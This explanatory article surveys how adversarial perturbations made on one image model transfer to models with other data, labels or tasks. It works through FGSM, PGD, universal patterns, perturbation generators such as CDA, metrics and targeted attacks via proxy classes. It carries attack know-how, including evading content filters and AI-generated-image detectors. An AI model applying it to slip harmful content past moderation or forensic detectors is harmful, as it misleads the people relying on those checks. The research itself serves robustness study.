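# Cross-Domain and Cross-Task Transfer of Adversarial Image Perturbations

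## What does it mean for a perturbation to cross domains or tasks?

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that a neural network gets it wrong, though a person would hardly notice the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also reported that images altered to mislead one network often misled others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on a separate set of images. Researchers call this transfer. It lets an attacker create the image using their own network, the surrogate model, and then send it to somebody else's, the target model.

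The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. In the simplest kind of transfer, the surrogate and target classify the same kind of photograph into the same categories, and differ only in how their layers are arranged. In cross-domain transfer, the perturbation works against a target trained on a different kind of image or with a different set of labels. For example, the surrogate might classify chest X-rays while the target classifies animals and furniture. In cross-task transfer, the perturbation works against a target with a different kind of output, such as a detector, which draws boxes around objects, or a segmentation network, which labels every pixel.

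### Computing a perturbation

A colour image is stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most an attacker may change any one of these numbers. Budgets of 8, 10 and 16 are common. Papers that rescale the numbers to between 0 and 1 write these budgets as 8/255, 10/255 and 16/255.

The limit applies to each number separately, so an attacker may change all of them at once. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated the effect on a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change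 in the output. Random noise under the same limit mostly cancels out. If all the weights are equal in size, its typical effect grows only with the square root of n, which makes it about 388 times weaker for this image.

Whether real networks are linear enough for this to explain their weakness is another matter. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts the explanation's main assumption. The recipe that Goodfellow and colleagues drew from it does not depend on settling this. It is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

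x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x is the original image, f is the surrogate and y is the correct label. The loss L rises as the surrogate's prediction moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves the corresponding pixel value by the full budget in that direction.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as the one-step case of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

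xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value more than ε from its original back to the limit. Values must also stay between 0 and 255. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget, but the example below starts from the original image. The example uses four grey pixels with invented gradients, a budget of 10 and a PGD step of 4.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
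|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 | 3 |
| Gradient at the original | +0.80 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.50 |
| After FGSM | 130 | 54 | 210 | 0 |
| After PGD step 1 | 124 | 60 | 204 | 0 |
| After PGD step 2 | 128 | 64 | 208 | 0 |
| After PGD step 3 | 130 | 68 | 210 | 0 |

Pixel C moves as far as pixel A, although its gradient is forty times smaller, because only the gradient's sign matters. Pixel D stops at 0, the lowest possible value. The third PGD step would take A and C to 132 and 212, but the projection returns them to 130 and 210. The two methods give different results for pixel B if its gradient turns positive after the first step. PGD then reverses direction and finishes at 68, while FGSM, which computes the gradient only once, moves the pixel to 54.

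Both methods need the surrogate's weights to compute a gradient. An attack with access to the target's weights is white-box, and one without it is black-box. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), adds a grey-box case for an attacker who knows, for instance, the architecture but not the weights. Some black-box attackers send the target many trial images and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs. A transfer attack is white-box on the surrogate and black-box on the target, and the attacker does not need to query the target before attacking it.

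### One image, every image, any image

FGSM and PGD compute a perturbation for one particular image and must be run again for each new one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, instead looked for a single fixed pattern v that changes a classifier's answer on most images when added to them. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change the classifier's answer for an image, the algorithm adds to v the smallest change that would move that image across the decision boundary, then projects v back within the budget. It repeats this process over the whole set until v works on a large enough share of the images. The attacker can then perturb a new image by adding v to it, without further optimization.

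A perturbation generator lies between these two. It is a second neural network, which takes in an image and puts out a perturbation made for that image in a single pass. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, train one as follows. The generator's output is scaled to fit the budget and added to the image, and the sum goes into the surrogate, whose weights stay fixed. A loss that rewards wrong answers then updates the generator. After training the attacker can throw the surrogate away. (The same set-up yields a universal perturbation if the generator receives one fixed random pattern in place of images.)

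*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) calls both universal patterns and generators "instance-agnostic" because neither requires new optimisation for each image, even though a generator's output does vary with the image.

Generators also make it harder to say what counts as another domain, because they are trained on images of their own. There are then three training sets to distinguish: the surrogate's, the generator's and the target's.

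### What surrogate and target can have in common

Nearly all work in this field refers back to ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Two ImageNet classifiers share both their training images and their label space, the set of classes a model can output. Classifiers can also share a label space without sharing images, as when two teams each collect their own pictures of cats and dogs. Stanford Cars, a common test dataset, has 196 classes of car, so a classifier trained on it has a different label space from ImageNet's, though both datasets consist of photographs. SVHN differs more from ImageNet in both images and labels, since it contains digits cropped from pictures of house numbers and has ten classes, one for each digit.

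The surrogate and target models may share a task, an architecture, both or neither. Models for different tasks often share an architecture, because most vision systems consist of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a smaller part on top that turns the features into labels, boxes or masks. The targets in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) include Faster R-CNN-ResNet50, a detector, and DeepLabv3-ResNet101, a segmentation network. Both have backbones from ResNet, a family of networks best known as image classifiers, and one of the paper's three surrogates was a ResNet-152.

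Pretrained weights are the easiest connection between two models to overlook. Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data, so developers commonly download one already trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer and continue training on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. The weights change, but they start from the ImageNet solution. A surrogate and target have shared pretraining when both start from weights trained on the same data. A bird classifier and a tumour classifier may have no fine-tuning images or labels in common and still start from the same public weights. Such a pair is related, but a description of their datasets alone would not reveal it.

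These properties tend to vary together, which makes it hard to tell which one a successful transfer depends on. To address this problem, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. That gives 3,540 ordered pairs of distinct surrogate and target, so they can compare pairs that share a backbone with pairs that do not, while holding each model's pretraining and training images fixed. All 60 detectors classify images as real or manipulated, so the design covers neither a change of labels nor a change of task. Still, it shows how to isolate the effect of one property, which few experiments across datasets or tasks come close to doing.

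### From a new architecture to nothing known

Two more works supply settings that the others lack. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, built two datasets for each of three simple tasks, one from Bing image searches and one from Google's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, trained generators with ImageNet images and classifiers only, then took seven other classification datasets as targets. At the near end stands the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, which varies only the architecture among its standard targets. The settings run roughly from near to far:

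| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Architecture only | Wang and colleagues: from a ResNet-50 to seven other ImageNet classifiers |
| Architecture, and the generator's own training images | *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*: a generator trained on paintings against one ImageNet classifier, with other ImageNet classifiers as targets |
| The target's training images, with the same labels | Alecci and colleagues: from a cat-or-dog classifier trained on Bing's pictures to one trained on Google's |
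| Training images and label space | Zhang and colleagues: from ImageNet classifiers to classifiers of birds, cars or aircraft |
| The kind of image as well | *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*: from a chest X-ray network to ImageNet classifiers |
| The task | Lu and colleagues: from public image classifiers to detectors and segmentation networks |
| Unknown: the owner discloses little or nothing | Lu and colleagues: from the same classifiers to Google's commercial image-analysis services |

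The rows of the table are not strictly ordered by distance between surrogate and target. The X-ray pair changes the images but keeps the task (classification), while moving from a classifier to a detector changes the task but can keep both everyday photographs and the backbone. The last row concerns the attacker's knowledge more than distance, since a commercial service may have a lot in common with the surrogate without anyone outside the company being able to tell. The surrogate and target can share pretraining in any row. The table leaves out the harder no-box setting, in which the attacker has no pretrained surrogate and only a handful of images.

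The ordinary definition of transfer stops working at the fourth row. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines an untargeted transfer as an image that makes both surrogate and target output something other than the correct label y. This assumes that both models have the label y, but a classifier of aircraft types has no label for "goldfish", and ImageNet has none for most aircraft types. Zhang and colleagues therefore require only that the target's output change, f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is now the target. For boxes and masks, even this criterion has to be replaced by some measure of how far the output has moved. Mismatched labels also affect how perturbations are made, because the loss in FGSM and PGD requires a label from the surrogate's list. This is one reason many cross-task attacks distort the surrogate's intermediate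 features instead.

Papers use "cross-domain" for several of these rows. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* applies it to both the second row, where the attacker has a classifier trained on the target's own data, and the fifth, where the attacker has no such classifier. *NAT* (2025) and *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) use it for the fourth row, other classification datasets. Wang and colleagues reserve it for shifts in both task and meaning, and call a change of training data alone "cross-dataset". Two papers can therefore both report cross-domain transfer after testing settings several rows apart, and their success rates can't be compared without checking which rows each tested.

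Alecci and colleagues divide the upper part of the table more precisely, into eight cases, according to whether attacker and victim match in dataset source, architecture and class balance (the proportion of examples in each class). *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) holds class balance fixed, which leaves four cases. Neither scheme covers the rows below the third, because attacker and victim always train for the same classification task.

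### What an attacker can know

The far rows matter because they are closer to a real attacker's situation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the owner of a deployed model is unlikely to reveal what it was trained on, and that finding out by sending it thousands of trial images is expensive and may alert the owner. When Alecci and colleagues set out to test the models of large technology companies, they needed data to train a surrogate but had "no clue about the victim's dataset".

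Sometimes the attacker does not know the task. Lu and colleagues describe content filters that combine several systems, such as one that reads text in an image and another that detects sexual content. Someone posting an illicit advertisement must get one image past both, so a perturbation that works only on classifiers may help little.

Keeping data private protects a model less than it seems to if the pretrained weights are public. A hospital may keep every scan private but still have fine-tuned a network that anyone can download. An attacker who picks the same network as a surrogate then shares the target's starting point without knowing it. Alecci and colleagues describe eight cases and note that, outside the white-box case, attackers cannot tell in advance which one they are in.

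## How is success measured when source and target have different labels?

When surrogate and target have no labels in common, researchers score the attack on the target alone. They run the target on the clean image and the perturbed one, then compare the two outputs with each other or with the correct label from the target's own label set. The same attack on the same target can get quite different scores depending on which comparison they use.

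### Counting changed labels

Post-attack accuracy is the share of perturbed images that the target still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues use it for all their target datasets. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count every change, whether or not the first prediction was right, so computing the rate does not require correct labels. Success among initially correct images excludes images the target got wrong before the attack. Mamede and colleagues chose this measure to separate the failures their attacks caused from errors the detectors already made.

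Suppose an attack lowers a target's accuracy on 100 images from 90% to 60%. The attack made some correct answers wrong, but it may also have made r wrong answers correct by accident. If b is the number of correct answers it made wrong, then 90 − b + r = 60, so b = 30 + r. Only 10 answers were wrong to begin with, so r is between 0 and 10, and b is between 30 and 40. The attack's success rate on the 90 initially correct images is therefore between 30/90 and 40/90, or 33% and 44%.

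The fooling rate also counts the r corrections and the s images that changed from one wrong label to another. It equals (30 + 2r + s)%, where r + s is at most 10. It therefore ranges from 30%, when r and s are both 0, to 50%, when r = 10.

| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 60 | 50 |
| Right before, wrong after | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 10 |
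| Same wrong label before and after | 10 | 0 |
| Post-attack accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Fooling rate | 30% | 50% |
| Success among initially correct images | 33% | 44% |

If an attack lowers accuracy from A to B, the fooling rate lies between A − B and (1 − A) + (1 − B), the sum of the two error rates. Success among initially correct images lies between (A − B)/A and (1 − B)/A. Both upper limits are capped at 100%. For example, *NAT* reports that an attack called FACL lowers the average accuracy of nine classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars from 90.81% to 44.05%, so the average fooling rate could be anywhere from 47% to 65%.

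The gap closes if the experimenter attacks only images that the target initially classifies correctly, because all three measures then contain the same information. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) similarly gets an exact conversion by attacking only the initially correct images and leaving the rest unchanged. No accidental corrections can occur, so post-attack accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate). Otherwise, the experimenter can close the gap by keeping the result for each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, recommends comparing success image by image as well as reporting clean accuracy.

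The name of a measure does not show how a paper computed it. *GENADA* (2026), on time series, uses "fooling rate" for the rate of changed predictions. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar images, cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the term but computes success only among images that were classified correctly before the attack. In *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), "attack success rate" is the share of all attacked images that end up mislabelled, including any that were mislabelled from the start, which would be 40% in the example above. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) also reports a transfer rate that counts only images that already fool the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate on 10 images out of 100 and the target on 8 of those 10, its transfer rate is 80%, although the attack would be of little use to an attacker.

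### Boxes, masks and rankings

Metrics for detectors and segmentation networks are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. Two 100-pixel boxes that share 50 pixels have an IoU of 50/150, or one third. In segmentation, mIoU is the average IoU over all classes. In detection, a box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU passes a threshold, often 0.5. Average precision summarises what fraction of the reported boxes are correct as the detector reports more of them, and mAP is its mean over classes.

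Both scores require images whose true boxes or masks have already been drawn. Not all ImageNet photographs have them, so when Lu and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet, they treated each model's output on the clean image as the truth. They did the same with Google's services, whose labels match no public dataset. The score on clean images is then 100 by construction. Like the fooling rate, this relative mAP or mIoU measures change, and it counts a corrected mistake as damage. It shouldn't be compared with an ordinary mAP, which starts from whatever the detector scores on clean images. Even when true boxes are available, differences between label lists can limit which classes can be scored. When Lu and colleagues tested a detector trained on one of two standard datasets, COCO and VOC, with images from the other, they could score only the 20 classes that the datasets share.

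Retrieval systems return a ranking, so there may be no predicted label to change. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries whose first result is a correct match, and recall at k is usually the share with at least one correct match in the first k results. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the positions of a query's correct matches. Retrieval mAP is the mean of these scores over all queries and, unlike detection mAP, doesn't involve bounding boxes. If a query has two correct matches, at positions 1 and 4, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. If a perturbation pushes them down to positions 5 and 10, it falls to (1/5 + 2/10)/2 = 0.20.

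### Noise, resizing and chance

Any change to an image disturbs a network a little. A noise baseline measures how much of an attack's damage comes from this alone, by adding random noise with the same budget as the attack and scoring the same target. The effect can be considerable. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Gaussian noise with a budget of 10 changed 17 to 24% of the labels predicted by three ImageNet classifiers.

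The kind of noise matters too. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε, while FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full ε, so noise of exactly +ε or −ε at each pixel is a fairer comparison. For comparisons between attacks, *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) similarly warns that one attack may transfer better simply because it changes the image more.

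Resizing can weaken a perturbation. The datasets that Zhang and colleagues attack range from 32 × 32 pixels (CIFAR-10 and SVHN) to 448 × 448 (birds, cars and aircraft), while their ImageNet training images are 224 × 224. Halving an image's width and height by averaging replaces each block of four pixels with their mean. A perturbation of +10, −10, −10 and +10 disappears, but +10 on all four survives in full. Their generators avoid the problem because the output is the same size as the input. Where resizing is necessary, the clean and noisy images must be resized too, or errors caused by the blur will be counted as the attack's success.

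Chance accuracy depends on the number of classes. On a balanced test set, random guessing is right 50% of the time with 2 classes and 0.5% with 200. A post-attack accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than chance for a two-class target but far above chance for a 200-class target. One way to adjust for this is to measure how much of the target's advantage over chance remains. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, a two-class target keeps (60 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 25%, of its advantage, and a 200-class target keeps 66%. If an attack replaces every answer with a random one, the expected fooling rate rises with the number of classes, from 50% with 2 to 99.5% with 200.

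Labels are also easier to change when classes closely resemble each other. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started with 19,025 photographs that seven ImageNet models all classified correctly, and produced 289,244 successful transfers. In 71% of these, the new label was already among the target model's five most likely labels for the clean image. About 85% of the altered dog pictures were classified as another kind of dog or a close relative. Their PGD attack had a budget of 38, well above the usual 8 to 16. Whether such errors are serious depends on the target model's purpose. They are serious for a bird classifier, because it is meant to tell birds apart and every mistake it can make is a confusion between birds.

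### When the target gives one answer to everything

Average accuracy can mislead, as *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows for detectors of AI-generated images. The study tested three detection methods, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, each of which passes an image through part of an image generator and measures how well the result matches the original. Using each method with four generators gave 12 detectors, which were tested on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per generator. When surrogate and target used different methods, perturbations with a budget of 8 lowered average accuracy to between 49.3% and 52.0%.

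Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors were mostly giving the same answer to every image. On a balanced test set, a constant answer is right exactly half the time, so the accuracy looks like that of random guessing. With AEROBLADE as the target, accuracy was 50.00% with a spread of 0.00 across all 16 combinations of generators, which random guessing would hardly ever produce. The detectors also seem to have default answers. AEROBLADE classified every image of pure noise as real, while DIRE, when trained on one of the generators, classified every one as fake.

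Such a collapse is still damaging, and noise alone doesn't explain it. On images from the generator FLUX, random noise of the same budget left DIRE at about 85% accuracy and LaRE² at about 75%. But the collapse doesn't give the attacker control over the answer. An attacker trying to pass a fake off as real always succeeds if the detector labels every image "real" and never succeeds if it labels every image "fake", yet accuracy is 50% in both cases. The white-box attacks in the same study reduced accuracy to nearly 0%, which requires making the detector label fake images as real and real images as fake.

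Partial collapse also occurs with many classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal patterns pushed most images into a few "dominant labels". Counting the target's predicted labels after the attack, or measuring its accuracy on each class, is enough to reveal this.

### Aiming at a class the surrogate lacks

So far, success has meant making the target model's output worse in any way. A targeted attack tries to make the target give one particular answer, usually by raising the surrogate's probability for that class. If the surrogate has no such class, the attacker needs a proxy class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, find one by running the surrogate's own images through the target and recording the answers in a table, the correspondence matrix. The target can only answer with its own classes, so if it has none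 for lizards, it may classify most of them as snakes. To make the target answer "snake", the attacker then uses "lizard" as the proxy class and perturbs other images to look like lizards to the surrogate.

This step requires sending unperturbed images to the target, but it needs only the predicted labels. The largest test used all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The matches were mostly intuitive and hardly depended on the target's architecture, so an attacker might guess them without querying the target.

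Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of using the proxy. TMIM, a relative of PGD with momentum, raises the surrogate's final probability for the proxy class. FDA works on intermediate features. For each of several layers ℓ, the attacker trains a small extra classifier to estimate the probability p that the layer's features f_ℓ come from a proxy-class image. The attack then maximises the average over those layers of

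p(proxy | f_ℓ(x′)) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x′) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖

The second term rewards moving the features away from those of the clean image, but its weight η was at most 0.00001. Both attacks had a budget of 16 and took 10 steps.

To build models without shared labels, the team formed 30 groups of five ImageNet classes each, such as "big cat", and split them into two sets of 15. They trained surrogates on one set and targets on the other. An easier split put related groups, such as house cats and big cats, on opposite sides. A harder one gave the surrogates all the dogs and the targets all the cats and most of the vehicles. The team used two surrogates together (a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121) to attack six target architectures, with about 3,300 images for each pairing of target and proxy class. In a third test, they used ImageNet surrogates to attack three classifiers trained on Places365, a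 dataset of 365 kinds of scene, with 5,000 images per pairing. The target classified every starting image correctly. The table gives some of the averages.

| Test | Target class | Proxy class | FDA: any error | FDA: chosen class | TMIM: chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier split | Terrier or retriever | Spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% | 13.8% |
| Easier split | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% | 6.2% |
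| Easier split | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Harder split | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8% | 44.8% | 8.1% |
| Harder split | Spider | Insect | 55.7% | 44.4% | 7.0% |
| Harder split | Fungus | Fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 88.9% | 59.5% | 2.0% |
| Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 83.7% | 6.6% | 0.1% |

Targeted transfer without shared labels is possible and works well for some classes. Collapse can't explain the result, because the same target models predicted "snake", "big cat" or "large vehicle" depending on the proxy. FDA reached at least 25% targeted success in 7 of the 11 pairings in the easier split but only 3 of the 10 in the harder one. Eight of the 20 Places365 pairings used a class that ImageNet also has, such as "shoe shop". Targeted success averaged 44% for these eight and 26% for the other twelve.

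The pairings were chosen for their strong correspondence, so these rates are weak evidence about a target class picked at random. Even so, some pairings failed to steer images to the target class. With boats as the proxy for large vehicles, 60% of images changed label, but only 2% were classified as large vehicles, less than the 4% expected if the errors had spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes. Success also depended on the starting image. With lizard as the proxy, 84% of monkey pictures were classified as snakes, but only 32% of clothing pictures were. Inkawhich and colleagues give no noise baseline, so it is unclear how much of TMIM's 24 to 32% error rate on the two splits noise alone would cause.

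An attacker who can query the target during the attack succeeds more often. For "snake", refining lizard-based FDA perturbations with 1,000 queries per image raised success from 56% to 86%. The same query method reached 41% when it did not start from those perturbations.

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, use no proxy class. Their generator, CD-MTA, trains only on ImageNet. It takes the image to be perturbed and an example image of the desired class, and learns to make the surrogate's intermediate features for the two similar. They point out that several earlier "cross-domain" targeted attacks computed their loss with a classifier trained on the target's own dataset, which gives the attacker information it is supposed to lack.

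The CD-MTA results also show why targeted success rates should be compared with chance. If an experimenter attacks each image once toward each of K classes, perturbations unrelated to the goal still succeed 1/K of the time, because the target model's label matches exactly one of the K goals. An earlier generator, CGNC, scored about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on 200 bird species, almost exactly the chance rates. CD-MTA reached 6 to 13% on the birds, at least ten times chance. On two ten-class datasets, where chance is 10%, it scored 9 to 13% (CIFAR-10) and only 6 to 7% (STL-10).

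## Can a generator trained on paintings or X-rays fool a photo classifier?

Naseer, Khan and colleagues took up this question in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, and later papers call their attack CDA. It builds on GAP, the perturbation generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, which learned from ImageNet photographs and attacked ImageNet classifiers. With a budget of 10, GAP changed the predicted label of 81% of images on VGG-16, 84% on VGG-19 and 98% on Inception-v3, when the target was the same network the generator had trained against. Other networks were harder to fool. A universal pattern that GAP made against ResNet-152 fooled that network on 80% of images but VGG-16 on only 32%. (This test limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.)

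CDA differs from GAP mainly in its training images and its loss. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic-book images or 10,000 chest X-rays, then used the generators to perturb ImageNet photographs.

### How CDA trains its generator

As in GAP, the generator learns against a frozen classifier, one whose weights stay fixed. Each training step goes as follows:

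1. The generator G takes in a training image x and puts out a whole new image G(x), which may look nothing like x.
2. Projection brings G(x) within the budget: x′ = min(x + ε, max(G(x), x − ε)).
3. The frozen classifier processes both x and x′.
4. A loss compares the two outputs, and its gradient passes back through the classifier to update the generator.

GAP keeps a perturbation within the budget by scaling the whole perturbation down until its largest change fits. Suppose the generator proposes changes of +40, −20 and +4 to three pixel values, and the budget is 10. GAP multiplies all three by 10/40, which gives +10, −5 and +1. CDA instead clips each value separately, which gives +10, −10 and +4, so its perturbations tend to use more of the budget.

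The training images need no labels. The loss requires a class y for each image, but this can be the classifier's own prediction on the clean image. A painting gets whichever ImageNet class the classifier scores highest.

### The relativistic loss

Let aₖ be the classifier's raw score for class k on the clean image, and a′ₖ its score on the perturbed one. Plain cross-entropy uses only the perturbed scores:

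CE = −log(exp(a′_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ))

CDA subtracts the clean scores first, and calls the result relativistic cross-entropy:

RCE = −log(exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ))

The generator learns to make this loss as large as possible. It grows when the score for y falls relative to its clean value while other scores rise. (The paper first writes the formula with probabilities, but its derivation uses raw scores, as here.) The two gradients look alike:

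∂CE/∂a′ᵢ = p′ᵢ − [i = y]

∂RCE/∂a′ᵢ = rᵢ − [i = y]

The bracket equals 1 for class y and 0 for every other class. The p′ᵢ are the usual class probabilities for the perturbed image, and the rᵢ are computed the same way from the differences a′ᵢ − aᵢ.

For example, a three-class classifier might give a clean photograph the scores 8 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck. Partway through training, the perturbed version scores 6, 3 and 1. The dog probability is still 0.95, so the cross-entropy gradient for the dog score is only −0.05. Subtracting the clean scores from the perturbed ones gives −2, +1 and 0, so r = 0.04 for dog and the relativistic gradient is −0.96. The table also includes GAP's main loss, which amounts to maximising the logarithm of the cross-entropy.

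| Perturbed scores (dog, cat, truck) | Gradient for dog: plain cross-entropy | GAP | Relativistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 (no change yet) | −0.003 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 (still "dog") | −0.05 | −0.97 | −0.96 |
| 2, 6, 1 (now "cat") | −0.98 | −0.24 | −1.00 |

Plain cross-entropy produces very small gradients for an image that the classifier gets right with confidence. Naseer and colleagues argue that the relativistic loss transfers better because its gradients are larger. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since they train with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels out the overall scale of gradients. How the loss weights images relative to one another may matter more. In the example, plain cross-entropy gives an image that already fools the classifier about 290 times the weight of an untouched one, while the relativistic loss weights them almost equally. GAP's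 logarithm also fixes the small gradients for images the classifier still gets right, but it reduces an image's weight once that image fools the classifier.

Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings against ResNet-152, using either the relativistic loss or plain cross-entropy. The relativistic loss raised fooling rates on four other ImageNet classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points, for example from 66% to 75% on DenseNet-121. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) compared CDA with GAP itself on five ImageNet classifiers, using each in turn as the frozen classifier and all five as targets. With paintings as training images, CDA had a smaller advantage, averaging a 77% fooling rate to GAP's 73%.

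### Foreign images with an ImageNet classifier

CDA's most impressive results come from tests in which only the generator's training images are foreign. The frozen classifier is an ordinary ImageNet model, and so is the target. These are the fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a budget of 10:

| Frozen classifier | Generator's training images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
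|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Paintings | 99.6% (same network) | 99.0% | 47.9% |
| VGG-16 | Comics | 99.8% (same network) | 99.6% | 58.2% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.8% (same network) | 99.4% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Paintings | 87.0% | 85.9% | 98.0% (same network) |
| ResNet-152 | Comics | 88.9% | 88.8% | 94.2% (same network) |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 95.4% | 93.3% | 99.0% (same network) |

Paintings and comics are nearly as good as ImageNet photographs for training the generator, and comics are slightly better against VGG-16. The target's architecture matters far more. VGG-19 is a deeper version of VGG-16, and a generator that fools one almost always fools the other, but it fools ResNet-152 only about half as often. An older universal pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made against VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 more often, at a rate of 63%.

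The attacker in these tests has a classifier trained on the target's own data and labels. Gonçalves and colleagues criticise the same advantage in targeted attacks, including CDA's targeted version. The tests are realistic for attacks on ImageNet classifiers, since an attacker can easily download another one, but they don't show what would happen if the target's training data were private.

### The ChexNet test

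Naseer and colleagues then replaced the classifier used to train the generators with one from another domain. They used ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They again trained generators on paintings, comics or X-rays, and tested them on photographs with three ImageNet classifiers. This time they also measured the effect of Gaussian noise. The table gives fooling rates.

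| Budget | Generator's training images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No generator: Gaussian noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| 10 | Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| 10 | Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| 10 | X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| 16 | No generator: Gaussian noise | 33.8% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| 16 | Paintings | 66.5% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| 16 | Comics | 67.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% |
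| 16 | X-rays | 62.1% | 34.5% | 31.8% |
| 32 | No generator: Gaussian noise | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |
| 32 | Paintings | 87.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| 32 | Comics | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| 32 | X-rays | 88.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

With a budget of 10 and X-rays as training images, the attack beats noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by only 4 on ResNet-50 and 3 on DenseNet-121. ResNet-50 correctly labels 67.7% of the perturbed photographs and 70.7% of the noisy ones. Even these small margins may overstate the attack's advantage, because the noise was probably smaller on average than the generator's changes.

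The paper's conclusion gives success rates of about 88% for generators trained on X-rays and 72% for those trained on comics, both at a perturbation budget of 32. At that budget, noise alone changes 40 to 61% of labels. The abstract reports rates of up to 99% at a budget of 10 for generators trained on "Paintings, Cartoons or Medical images", but that figure comes from paintings and comics with an ImageNet classifier. The paper's highest rate for X-rays at a budget of 10 is 41%.

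### Did ChexNet start from ImageNet?

ChexNet would be a better test of transfer between unrelated networks if it had never been trained on ImageNet. An earlier version of *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reports random starting weights, but the final version reports weights pretrained on ImageNet. *CheXtransfer* (2021), a study of chest X-ray models, cites CheXNet as an example of ImageNet pretraining, which it calls the standard approach. CDA's released code, *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*, doesn't show which ChexNet weights the attack used, because it provides generators for four ImageNet classifiers but none for ChexNet.

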